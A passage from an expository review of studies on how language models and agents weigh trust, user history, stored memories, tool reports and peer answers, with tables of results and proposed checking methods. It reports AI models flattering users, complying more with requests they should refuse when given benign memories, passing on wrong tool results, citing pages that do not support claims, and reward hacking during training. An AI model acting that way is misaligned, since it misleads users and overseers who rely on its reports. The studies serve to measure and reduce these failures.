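The agents also relied on trust when it had little relevance. An agent can read a deal's value from its own table, and the proposer's honesty doesn't change that value. Yet when an offer was better than no deal, agents accepted it 46% to 58% of the time from a proposer they trusted and only 19% to 42% of the time from one they distrusted. Rejecting such an offer to hold out for more can be good bargaining, but one agent reasoned that low trust in the proposer made a deal "objectively bad for me". Trust never led these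 agents to accept an offer worse than no deal, so a good record didn't override figures they could see.

Outside experiments, agents often have no track record to consult. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that MCP and A2A, the two main protocols agents use to find tools and one another, let providers list their skills but not their success rates. Small failure rates then add up unnoticed. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, the final result is right only about 61% of the time. Mittal proposes adding track records that expire when the model behind an agent changes.

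### Does a user earn trust in the same way?

A model can also have a history with its user, through a long conversation or memories saved from earlier ones. If it then accepts a false claim from the user, it may be relying on the user's record of being right, adapting to the user's tastes, or may just have become more agreeable. Only the first is like trusting D. Most research measures the resulting wrongful agreement with the user, known as sycophancy.

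Models do respond to a stated record when it belongs to someone else. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models had answered correctly and added a source's claim in favour of a wrong answer. When the prompt gave the percentage of earlier questions the source had got right, models switched to the source's answer more often as that percentage rose.

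Switching to a more reliable source's answer can be reasonable. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, a source is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the source is right about 83% of the time. A model that can work out the answer step by step should still work it out.

The user had less influence than a credible source. When the two supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly sided with the source. Telling models that only a private grader would see the answer barely changed how often they followed the user, which suggests that they weren't doing so just to please the user.

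Making a model resist its users may also make it resist good evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had first got wrong. Prompts that warned against deferring to users lowered both rates.

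Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, tested something closer to a stated history of good conduct. They described a person as high or low in competence, kindness and integrity, then asked models to rate the person as a manager or decide how large a loan to give them. Describing a manager as competent instead of incompetent raised the models' ratings by 3.6 points on average and people's by 1.6. The descriptions were the only information the models had about the person, so they deserved a lot of weight. The study did not test whether models check a trusted person less, because the person described was a third party and the models had no claims by that person to check.

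### Profiles, long conversations and warmth

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages for fictional users and labelled how well supported each claim was. To exclude warranted agreement, they counted only responses that failed to challenge a claim when they should have. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of these failures by 7.0 percentage points, while somebody else's profile made little difference. The user's own profile raised the rate by 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 21.4 points for the much older GPT-4o Mini.

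Long personal conversations raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when written for a different fictional user. An equally long series of questions and answers about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points, so length alone doesn't make models more agreeable. To rely on the user's accuracy, the models would have needed some evidence of it, and the experiment didn't vary how often users had been right.

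*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with real conversations. The researchers collected two weeks of chats from 38 students, then asked models for advice about ten personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Giving the models memory profiles distilled from the chats raised the share of answers that found no fault with the user by 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Giving them the full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of the difference. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

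Warmth can make a model less reliable even without any shared history. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warmer made more errors, especially when a user expressed emotion along with a false belief. A chatbot could therefore agree more with a user after a long friendship, even if the user had been wrong throughout.

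### Memories that keep the claim and lose the correction

Stored memories can make a user's old mistake more persuasive. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked the model a related question. Some models saw the whole conversation, and others saw only what a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the one that the user's misconception supported:

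| What GPT-5.2 saw | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The increase on moral questions may partly come from models trying to answer according to the user's values. But the memories also left out evidence. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had argued against the misconception (42%) or supported it (44%), apparently because the system stored the user's claim and dropped the assistant's objection. The rate fell to 7% if the user had admitted the mistake.

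When the user had been right and the model would have been wrong on its own, memories of the user's correct beliefs fixed 72% to 87% of the moral answers and roughly 40% of the scientific ones. The model seems to have given stored claims a lot of weight whether they were true or false. Each memory held one belief and no record of how often the user had been right, so this differs from trusting a reliable user.

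Developers don't have to make an agent recheck every memory each time it acts. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* also describes a program that applies the paper's checking rule to the remembered facts that a planned action depends on. In one test, the program reduced checking overhead by 34% compared with a fixed policy and let no harmful actions through. An agent using it could rely on a remembered address to suggest a restaurant but confirm the address before sending a parcel.

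### An innocent history and a suspicious request

The closest evidence that a good history lowers scrutiny comes from safety tests. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave older models true, harmless memories of a user's routines, hobbies and work, then made requests that the models should refuse. GPT-4o complied with 14.5% of these requests without memories and 25% to 29% with them, depending on the memory system. The other four models also complied more often when they had memories, whichever memory system was used.

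In a further test, Guo and colleagues added conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble, to the models' memory. Compliance rose mainly for requests related to that theme, whereas a general impression of good character would have raised it for unrelated requests too. The models therefore seem to have relied at least partly on the resemblance between memory and request, finding an innocent explanation for the request in the earlier conversations. Neither this resemblance nor a user's apparent good character is a good reason to comply with a request that is harmful whoever makes it.

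Sometimes an agent should examine a customer's history. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, built tasks in which the first page often points to the wrong decision. For example, a refund request may look fraudulent until the agent opens the order history. On the shop tasks, eight models visited only 27% to 51% of the pages they needed. Across all the tasks, 12.6% of runs cited invented facts. Hints about where to look raised the share of necessary pages visited on the shop tasks by 16 points and decision scores by 11. The agents investigated too little even without a trusted partner who might have led them to check less.

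None of these experiments both gives a user a record of being right and measures how often the model checks a false claim from that user. So we don't know whether models check a user with a good record less, as happened with D in Chen's game. A test could use a developer who has sent a coding agent 20 bug reports, all correct in one version and half of them wrong in another. The developer would then report a bug that doesn't exist, and the experimenters would read the logs to see whether the agent tried to reproduce it before changing the code. A third version, with an equally long and friendly conversation but no earlier bug reports, would separate the effect of the record from that of familiarity.

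## Assurances from tools, and checking them in a separate step

Agents rely on software tools as well as on partners and users, and a tool's output often includes a claim about the case at hand. For example, a static analyser, which examines code without running it, might report that a function checks an index before using it to read from an array, so the function can't read memory outside the array. A model auditing the function has the same code, so it can look for the check itself or rely on the report.

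The analyser's report is evidence about the specific case, but it is only as strong as the analyser's track record. Reading the line itself would nearly settle the matter. A model that reports as if it had read the line when it hasn't is substituting the analyser's track record for verification.

### The same function with true and false notes

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured how models treat such reports. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each made up of a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors judged functions vulnerable or safe in 16,572 audits. (The same model with reasoning switched on and off counts as two configurations.)

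Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser, which lists risky operations such as array reads and divisions. For each operation it gives assurances, which are conditions that always hold when the program gets there, and alarms, which are things the function doesn't guarantee. The models saw functions with one of six sets of notes:

- no notes
- all the true notes
- only the true notes about operations that the repair affected
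- only true notes about other operations
- false assurances, which claimed that a flawed function contained the check it lacked
- false alarms, which claimed that a check in a repaired function was missing or didn't work

Reading the function was enough to refute the false notes. Liu and Gao compared them with true notes about the same operations, so any consistent difference in the verdicts must come from whether the notes were true.

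The prompt described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", which gave the tool a perfect reputation and probably made the models trust it more. But that description applied equally to assurances and alarms, so it doesn't explain why the models treated them differently.

### Assurances mislead, alarms mostly don't

True notes barely helped. In the two configurations that Liu and Gao tested for this, showing all the true notes raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance (the 95% interval for one of them runs from −3 to +7). The effect of false notes depended on what they claimed. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the first four configurations:

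| Model | Flawed functions, true notes | Flawed functions, false assurances | Repaired functions, true notes | Repaired functions, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash (reasoning) | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro (reasoning) | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances also made four of the seven other models significantly worse at detecting real flaws, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they raised it in two.

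False assurances lowered detection by as much as 19 points, but the drop was about 8 points in both deepseek-chat and qwen-plus when Liu and Gao pooled all the functions they used. Qwen-plus seemed unaffected on the first set of functions but lost 11 points on a later one, so a test on about 80 functions can miss the effect.

The written answers suggest a reason for the difference. When given an alarm, the models typically looked at the operation, found the check and quoted it. With an assurance, they more often repeated it as fact and went no further. By a cautious keyword count, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in 28%. Qwen-plus was an exception, disputing false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

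Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, review studies of people that separate the same two behaviours: "reliance", taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well, and "compliance", acting on an alarm. People who have seen many false alarms spend time verifying new alarms, and people who have seen a system miss hazards monitor it more closely. The models had seen no errors by this analyser, but they may have learned in training that static analysers are notorious for false alarms. In that case, their suspicion of its alarms was also based on track record, that of static analysers in general.

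### A measure that takes direction into account

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much a model defers to a tool. A model that already calls nearly every function vulnerable can't move much further when it sees a false alarm, so it will look resistant. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes moved verdicts towards whatever the notes claimed:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for flawed functions

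alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for repaired functions

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

If a model follows both kinds of false note equally, the asymmetry is zero. For deepseek-chat, the assurance shift is roughly 0.1 and the alarm shift is −0.12, so the asymmetry is about 0.2. The alarm shift is negative because false alarms made the model call repaired functions safe more often.

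Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing the results for the first four configurations, which averaged 0.13. They then wrote down their hypothesis and analysis before running seven new models. These averaged 0.16, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.24, and six of the seven had a positive asymmetry. The exception, kimi-k2.6, called 79% of functions vulnerable even with true notes, and neither kind of false note changed that rate.

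The replication is good evidence that the asymmetry is real, but a model could score positive without trusting assurances if it became more lenient after both kinds of false note. The new models did move towards "safe" after both, by 11 points for assurances and 6 for alarms. The written answers are better evidence that the models scrutinise alarms more than assurances.

### Whether models can refute an assurance

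Finding an existing check may be easier than establishing that one is missing. To test this, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat each function and its notes in a separate call that did not ask for an audit. The model had to mark every claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quote the line that decided it.

| Claims | Refuted | Confirmed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assurances | 76% | 10% | 14% |
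| True assurances | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| False alarms | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| True alarms | 45% | 31% | 24% |

So the model could refute most false assurances when it had to check them. It refuted all the false claims about a function less often when they were assurances than when they were alarms, so the difficulty of refuting assurances may explain part of the asymmetry. But much of it seems to come from the model not checking them.

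The table also shows that a refutation is stronger evidence against an assurance than against an alarm. The model refuted false assurances about 38 times as often as true ones (76% to 2%), although the 2% comes from only a handful of claims. It refuted false alarms less than twice as often as true ones (79% to 45%). If half of the claims of each kind were false, a refuted assurance would be 97% likely to be false, and a refuted alarm only 64%.

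That makes the earlier results on false alarms look less impressive. Deepseek-chat rejects many alarms whether or not they are true, and the experiment used false alarms only on repaired functions, where rejecting them is always right. In real use, it would also reject true alarms.

### Changing the notes or the instructions

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table shows how each changed deepseek-chat's detection of flaws when the notes contained false assurances. The sets of functions don't overlap.

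| Change | Functions | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to quote the code before relying on a note | First set | +11 |
| Assurances reworded as claims "to verify" | First set | +18 |
| Assurances removed | First set | No effect |
| Cited lines of code printed beside the notes | First set | No effect |
| Assurances reworded, repeated | New set | +8 |
| Verdict first, notes afterwards | Development set | +5 |
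| Separate check, refuted claims withheld | Development set | +6 |
| Separate check, refuted claims shown | Development set | +13 |
| Verdict first and separate check | Development set | +6 |
| Separate check, refuted claims shown, repeated | Final test set | +12 |

Rewording the assurances seemed to work very well at first (adjusted p = 0.001), but on new functions the gain was no longer significant (p = 0.30). Liu and Gao had picked the best of four changes using the same functions that measured its effect, which tends to favor lucky results. Rewording may still help. The second test covered only 66 flawed functions, and a rough 95% interval for the gain runs from −4 to +19 points, which includes the 12-point gain that checking in a separate step later achieved.

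Printing the cited line beside each note showed the model the contradiction directly but made no difference. Removing the assurances didn't help when they were false either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

Getting a verdict before showing the notes is similar to the order suggested earlier for judges that see a previous score. Getting the verdict first did little against false assurances, but it was the only change that made true notes useful, raising accuracy by 5 points.

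Giving a model a checklist can also make its judgments worse. In a small preliminary experiment, deepseek-chat judged both versions of a function correctly in 10 of 30 pairs without notes, but in only 5 or 6 when it had to work through true notes as a checklist. After going through every item, it was more likely to call the function safe.

### Checking each claim in a separate call

The most successful method used the separate call described above. The audit then received the confirmed notes, the unclear notes marked as unclear, and a list of the claims the code contradicted.

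Liu and Gao fixed the method and the analysis in advance, then ran the method once on 300 unseen pairs. Deepseek-chat detected 66% of the 141 flawed functions with false assurances, up from 54% (p = 0.002), and its accuracy did not change when the notes were true. The number of answers disputing a note rose from 56 to 114.

For qwen-plus the gain was only 6 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Its detection of flaws with true notes fell by 5 points, which could also be due to chance. If both figures are right, qwen-plus would find more flaws with separate checking only if at least 45% of the flawed functions came with false assurances, and an analyser that produced so many would be too unreliable to use.

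A separate call could work where an instruction fails because checking is its only task. During an audit, the model also has to trace values, look for other flaws and reach a verdict, so it can skip a claim and still give an answer that looks complete. The separate call has to return a status and a quotation for every claim.

However, the auditing model may still be relying on another source instead of checking the code itself. Showing it the refuted claims with a warning not to rely on them worked better than leaving them out. This suggests that the audit improves partly because the model now relies on the checker, which has examined the code.

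Reviewing work in a fresh session isn't enough by itself. For *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model that wrote the pieces scored 28.6% when it reviewed them in a new session and 27.1% in the original one (p = 0.26), on a scale that combines finding errors with avoiding false reports. Song's earlier report, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), found a clearer advantage for new sessions, but the later analysis left out a run whose origin Song couldn't confirm.

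Using a different model for one of the reviews may help more. Two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Since the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

Specific questions seem to matter more than a fresh session. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had Llama 65B, an old model, draft lists, such as politicians born in a given city, and then write and answer questions to check each entry. On the easier lists, 17% of the entries were right without checking, 29% when the model answered the questions with its draft in view, and 36% when it answered them in a separate prompt without the draft.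 On the harder lists, the figures were 12%, 15% and 21%. Asking the questions accounted for most of the gain on the easier lists. On the harder ones, most of it came from hiding the draft, since a model tends to repeat earlier mistakes that it can see.

### What a separate check costs

Liu and Gao's method doubles the number of calls, although the extra call has a short answer. The earlier checking rule shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose that 2% of functions are flawed and that the analyser gives false assurances for one in ten of those. A 12-point gain in detecting the flaws in that tenth would find one more flaw in about every 4,200 functions. At five cents a call, the check pays for itself if a missed flaw costs more than about $210, which most security flaws would.

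This assumes that checking does no harm when the notes are true. In the example, a loss of just 1.3 points on the other nine-tenths of the flawed functions would cancel the gain. The test can't rule out such a loss, because the 95% interval for the change with true notes runs from −4 to +5. A developer might reduce both the risk and the number of checks by checking only the assurances, since deepseek-chat's refutations of alarms are such weak evidence. Liu and Gao didn't test this.

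*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a judge that grades an agent's work against a list of criteria. One model searches the agent's logs and files and proposes claims about them. A separate call then sees only a claim and the passage cited for it, so the first model's reasoning can't influence it. An ordinary program compares exact values. With GPT-5.6 Sol, removing the claim checks cut the cost by 40% and lowered the score for detecting unmet criteria from 0.96 to 0.93. The checks therefore raised the cost by two-thirds and closed nearly half of the gap to a perfect score.

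### Wrong results from other tools

Models also defer to tools outside code analysis. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search, a second agent that summarised documents, and a program that ran code, then replaced some of the results with plausible wrong ones. The models passed on the wrong content 68% of the time with the web search, 40% with the summarising agent and 36% with the code program. Even on questions they usually answered correctly without the tool, the rates were 56%, 27% and 34%.

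Some of this is reasonable, because a program that runs code almost never gets arithmetic wrong, and the models alone solved only 85% of the problems. But the models also accepted about a quarter of the results that were wrong by a factor of two or more, which is harder to justify.

Models also passed on wrong tool results despite evidence of the error in their own reasoning. When two Qwen models passed on a wrong result from the code tool, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and usually included the correct value. Across all the models, only about 4% of the answers that passed on wrong search or code results warned the user.

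Across six of the models, telling them to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the rates from 75% to 70% for search, 39% to 35% for summaries and 40% to 30% for code, without reducing accuracy when the tools were right. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge lowered the rates more for search and summaries, but reduced accuracy by 3 to 4 points when those tools were right. Labelling search results as low-reliability lowered the rate by only 5 points.

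A model may also accept a tool's answer without checking the tool's own warnings. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave small, old Qwen models a program that sorted research papers by subject. The largest model's answers matched the program's 98% to 99% of the time. This was mostly sensible, because the program was right far more often than the model alone. But the program could also return a score meant to flag its likely mistakes, and in 83% of cases the model called the program once and never requested the score.

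An assurance may also cover less than the model assumes. In one task in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the records described something spatially impossible. Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that doesn't check for spatial impossibility, then concluded that the timestamps "have been verified and are in full alignment". None of the models tested worked out the inconsistency for itself. Checking the accuracy of the tool's report wouldn't have helped, because the tool had never examined whether the records were spatially possible.

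### Citations as assurances to the reader

When a research agent cites a web page for a claim, it assures the reader that the page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested this for 14 models by fetching the cited pages and having a language model compare them with the claims. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims that cited them. A reader who checks only that the link opens and the page looks relevant would miss most of the failures.

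More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the pages were still on topic.

The true rates of support may be somewhat higher, because the evaluation counted uncertain cases as unsupported and applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the agent may not have meant it to cover. But a reader would also have trouble telling which sentences a citation covers.

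## Training models to use history and evidence separately

The remedies so far change what a model sees or how many calls it makes. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers adjust the weights so that the model better predicts each next word in example texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and researchers adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

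Both methods train the model to do whatever works on the training examples. If the source with the good record is always right in those examples, the model can get a perfect score by copying it, and learning to check would not improve that score.

### Two peers, one of them always right

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions with the help of other agents, called peers. In their first experiments, one peer was always right and the other always wrong. The model saw how both had answered five earlier questions, then their answers to a new one. Training rewarded only a correct final answer.

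Zhou and colleagues then tested the trained models in two situations that never came up in training. In the first, the reversed-history test, the peer with the good record was wrong and the other was right. In the second, both peers were wrong. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly, first when the peers gave only their answers and then when they also gave their reasoning.

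| Model and questions | Answers only, as in training | Reversed | Both wrong | With reasoning, as in training | Reversed | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, maths | 73.0 | 62.2 | 5.4 | 86.5 | 81.1 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, maths | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, coding | 75.7 | 67.6 | 12.2 | 86.5 | 89.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, coding | 59.5 | 51.4 | 5.4 | 83.8 | 85.1 | 20.3 |

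Reversing the history made little difference, so the models had mostly learned to choose between the two current answers and hardly used the history. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a fault, but it is closer to a strength in a model that is supposed to examine the case at hand, provided that the model prefers the right answer for good reasons.

The results with two wrong peers suggest that Qwen often didn't check the answers. Its accuracy on maths fell from 73.0% to 5.4%, although it had solved 51.4% of the questions alone before any of this training. One of the two answers had always been right in training, so the model could do well by picking the more plausible one without checking whether both were wrong.

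These tests were small. The maths percentages all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 37, so Qwen's 11-point loss under reversed history is probably a difference of four questions. But the drop with two wrong peers is far too large to be due to chance.

### Reading the record before the answers

Zhou and colleagues wanted models to use the record more, so they split the task into two stages. In the first, the model gets only the history and writes a profile of how reliable each peer has been. In the second, it gets the profile, the new question and the peers' answers to it, but not the history. Separate checking calls and ECR-Agent's neutral case summary also withhold information that might distort a step, but that step is the assessment of the case rather than of the record.

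In the examples that Zhou and colleagues print, the history doesn't show which old answers were right. The model has to grade them itself, so its profile is only as good as its grading.

During training, the first stage ends by naming the most trustworthy peer, and the model earns 1 point for the right name and 0 for any other. The second stage earns its reward for a correct final answer. Zhou and colleagues also tried the naming reward without splitting the task. The results for Qwen2.5-3B, in percentages of correct answers, were:

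| Questions | One stage | One stage, naming reward | Two stages | Two stages, naming reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, answers only | 73.0 | 62.2 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| Maths, with reasoning | 86.5 | 75.7 | 94.6 | 100 |
| Coding, answers only | 75.7 | 55.4 | 77.0 | 89.2 |
| Coding, with reasoning | 86.5 | 82.4 | 91.9 | 100 |

The naming reward helped when there were two stages but did harm when there was only one. When the model could see the present answers, it could name the reliable peer without using the history. That peer was also right about the present question, so the model could pick the answer that looked better and name whoever gave it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward without learning what it was meant to teach. Withholding the present answers from the first of the two stages removes this shortcut.

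This explains why the model didn't learn to read the history from the reward, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell, because a model that picked the right present answer would have earned both rewards. The fall on maths from 73.0% to 62.2% is again a difference of only about four questions, but the 20-point fall on coding is harder to attribute to chance.

The two scores of 100% are less impressive than they look because one peer was always right. A program that identified that peer from the history and copied its answer would also have scored 100%.

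### When the trusted peer is wrong

The main experiments used four peers and harder multiple-choice questions. The test sets had 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and 40 from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Zhou and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models and used the two-stage prompts on larger models without training them.

In the adversarial version, one model wrote all four peers' answers. It justified the correct answer for one peer and introduced errors for the other three. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU-Pro when the peers gave only their answers and the first stage had to name the best peer.

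| Model | Alone | Peers, no history | Peers and profile | Peers and profile, history reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (trained) | 70.0 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (trained) | 71.1 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 87.8 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 84.4 | 87.8 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6 | 84.4 | 97.8 | 66.7 |

The profile helped every model as long as the good peer kept performing well, but when the history was misleading, every model did worse than it had alone.

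Gemini 3 Flash lost the most accuracy. Zhou and colleagues ran the reversed-history test on it in eight settings, which differed in the questions, the format of the profile and whether the peers gave their reasoning. Its accuracy fell by at least 30 points in all eight and by more than 40 in four. The largest drop was on GPQA, from 97.5% to 35.0%. Gemini had answered 90% of those questions correctly alone, so it gave up correct answers on more than half of the test because a peer with a record of five good answers disagreed.

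Five correct answers in a row don't justify that much deference. Someone who began with no idea of the peer's accuracy should then estimate it at 6 in 7, or 86%. That is about Gemini's own accuracy on MMLU-Pro and lower than its accuracy on GPQA. In the GPQA setting with the 62.5-point drop, using the profile instead of ignoring the history raised Gemini's score by 10 points when the trusted peer was right and lowered it by 52.5 points when the history was reversed. If these figures are typical, the profile helps overall only when reversals happen less than 16% of the time. The trusted peer never failed in the ordinary test, so the ordinary scores don't reflect this loss.

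Zhou and colleagues regard the large drops as confirmation that their method works, because the drops show that the models use the record. They also acknowledge the risk of relying on a peer that later fails. Both readings are fair, since the method was meant to increase trust in reliable peers and it did. But separating the stages gave the history more weight without adding any check of the present answer. The second stage can still solve the question itself, though the training doesn't reward it for doing so when copying is enough.

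GPT-5-mini was much less affected, losing 2.5 to 10 points across the same eight settings. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it weighed the record against a stronger check of its own. It may also have used the record less, since it answered only three more MMLU-Pro questions correctly with the profile than without it.

A profile can also be wrong about which peer is reliable. On GPQA, the larger models identified the reliable peer 85% to 93% of the time, while the two small ones did so 40% to 53% of the time (chance is 25%). A model that can't answer hard questions is also bad at grading other agents' answers to them. This would matter less in most real systems, because a log of past patches would show which ones had failed.

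In a more natural version of the test, four different models served as the peers and answered as well as they could. Gemini 3 Flash was the strong peer, though not always correct, and the other three were much weaker. The gains for large models were mostly small. Gemini 3 Flash had little to learn from a copy of itself, and it did slightly worse on GPQA with a profile that had to name a peer (85.0%) than with no history (92.5%).

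Much of the benefit may come from the two-stage prompts rather than the training. In the adversarial MMLU-Pro setting, Qwen3-4B scored 84.4% without the training and 82.2% with it. In the natural setting, it scored 82.2% without the training and 71.1% with it. Training did help Qwen3-8B, which rose from 70.0% to 83.3% in the adversarial setting.

### Peers who used to agree

*Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) introduced KAIROS, another quiz in which a model sees its peers' answers to earlier questions and to the current one. The experimenters control how often each peer agreed with the model in the past, from never to always, and whether that peer agrees now.

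This "rapport" measures a peer's similarity to the model, which is a poor substitute for reliability. If a model got 60% of the old questions right, a peer that always agreed with it also got 60% right, and a peer that never agreed got at most 40%. Past agreement is therefore some evidence of a peer's accuracy, but it can't show that the peer is more accurate than the model. It still influenced models' answers. An untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model kept 20% to 30% fewer of its correct answers when the peer contradicting it had always agreed with it in the past than when the peer had never agreed.

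The KAIROS experiments also show that reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy but make it lose more accuracy when peers are present. The table covers questions on logic, code and maths. Both kinds of training gave the same reward for a correct answer. Each pair of figures shows the percentage correct without peers and then with them.

| Model | Before training | Trained without peers | Trained with peers |
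|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40 → 42 | 65 → 55 | 64 → 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46 → 46 | 81 → 66 | 74 → 73 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55 → 53 | 85 → 72 | 83 → 77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34 → 32 | 51 → 42 | 45 → 45 |

Before training, the presence of peers barely changed the models' scores. After training without peers, all four models scored 8 to 15 points lower when peers were present. This drop erased part of their gain from training, but they were still more accurate with peers than the untrained models were.

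Some of this loss would occur even if the models' response to peers hadn't changed. Suppose peers talk a model out of 20% of its correct answers and correct 20% of its wrong ones. A model that starts at 46% accuracy would gain about 2 points, because it has more wrong answers than right ones, while a model that starts at 81% would lose about 12 points. A larger drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that training made a model more deferential.

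Including peers in the training examples nearly eliminated the loss for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, though Llama-3.2-3B had also learned less to begin with. It halved the loss for Qwen2.5-14B and did nothing for Qwen2.5-3B. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers did worse than reinforcement learning, even when the examples included peers. Across the five models trained and all four kinds of question, the average score with peers present was 52% before training, about 45% after this fine-tuning, and 59% after reinforcement learning with peers.

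Prompts that encouraged models to trust their own judgement helped large models resist peers but made smaller ones less robust. None of these methods included information about a peer's past accuracy, so even the most successful don't show that a model can learn to weigh a good record properly.

### Learning from an ideal reasoner's guesses

A model that has to learn from history also needs examples of how far to trust that history after one observation or after three, which correct answers alone don't provide. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) compared training on correct answers with training on the predictions of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly, in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

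The task was to recommend flights to a simulated user who had fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price but never stated them. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user wanted. There were 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for a program called the Bayesian Assistant to track the probability of each. It started with all 624 equally likely and updated the probabilities after each choice. It predicted the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

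Untrained models learned much less. Llama 3 70B, one of the better ones, reached 58% after five rounds, while most small models stayed close to the 33% expected by chance. Asking the models to reason step by step or giving them 30 rounds instead of five didn't help much.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models in two ways. In "oracle" teaching, the assistant in the example conversations always recommended the flight the user wanted. In Bayesian teaching, the conversations showed the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

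| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Models trained on the examples with mistakes did better, by 13 to 15 points. A likely reason is that the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences that nobody could yet infer. Suppose the evidence so far makes the cheapest flight 60% likely to be the user's choice. Under oracle teaching, 40% of such examples would show a different flight, and the model would have to average over many of them to learn that the cheapest is the best guess. The Bayesian Assistant recommends the cheapest flight every time, so each example shows the best guess given the evidence. With unlimited examples, oracle teaching should lead to the same guesses, but Qiu and colleagues used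 only ten conversations per simulated user.

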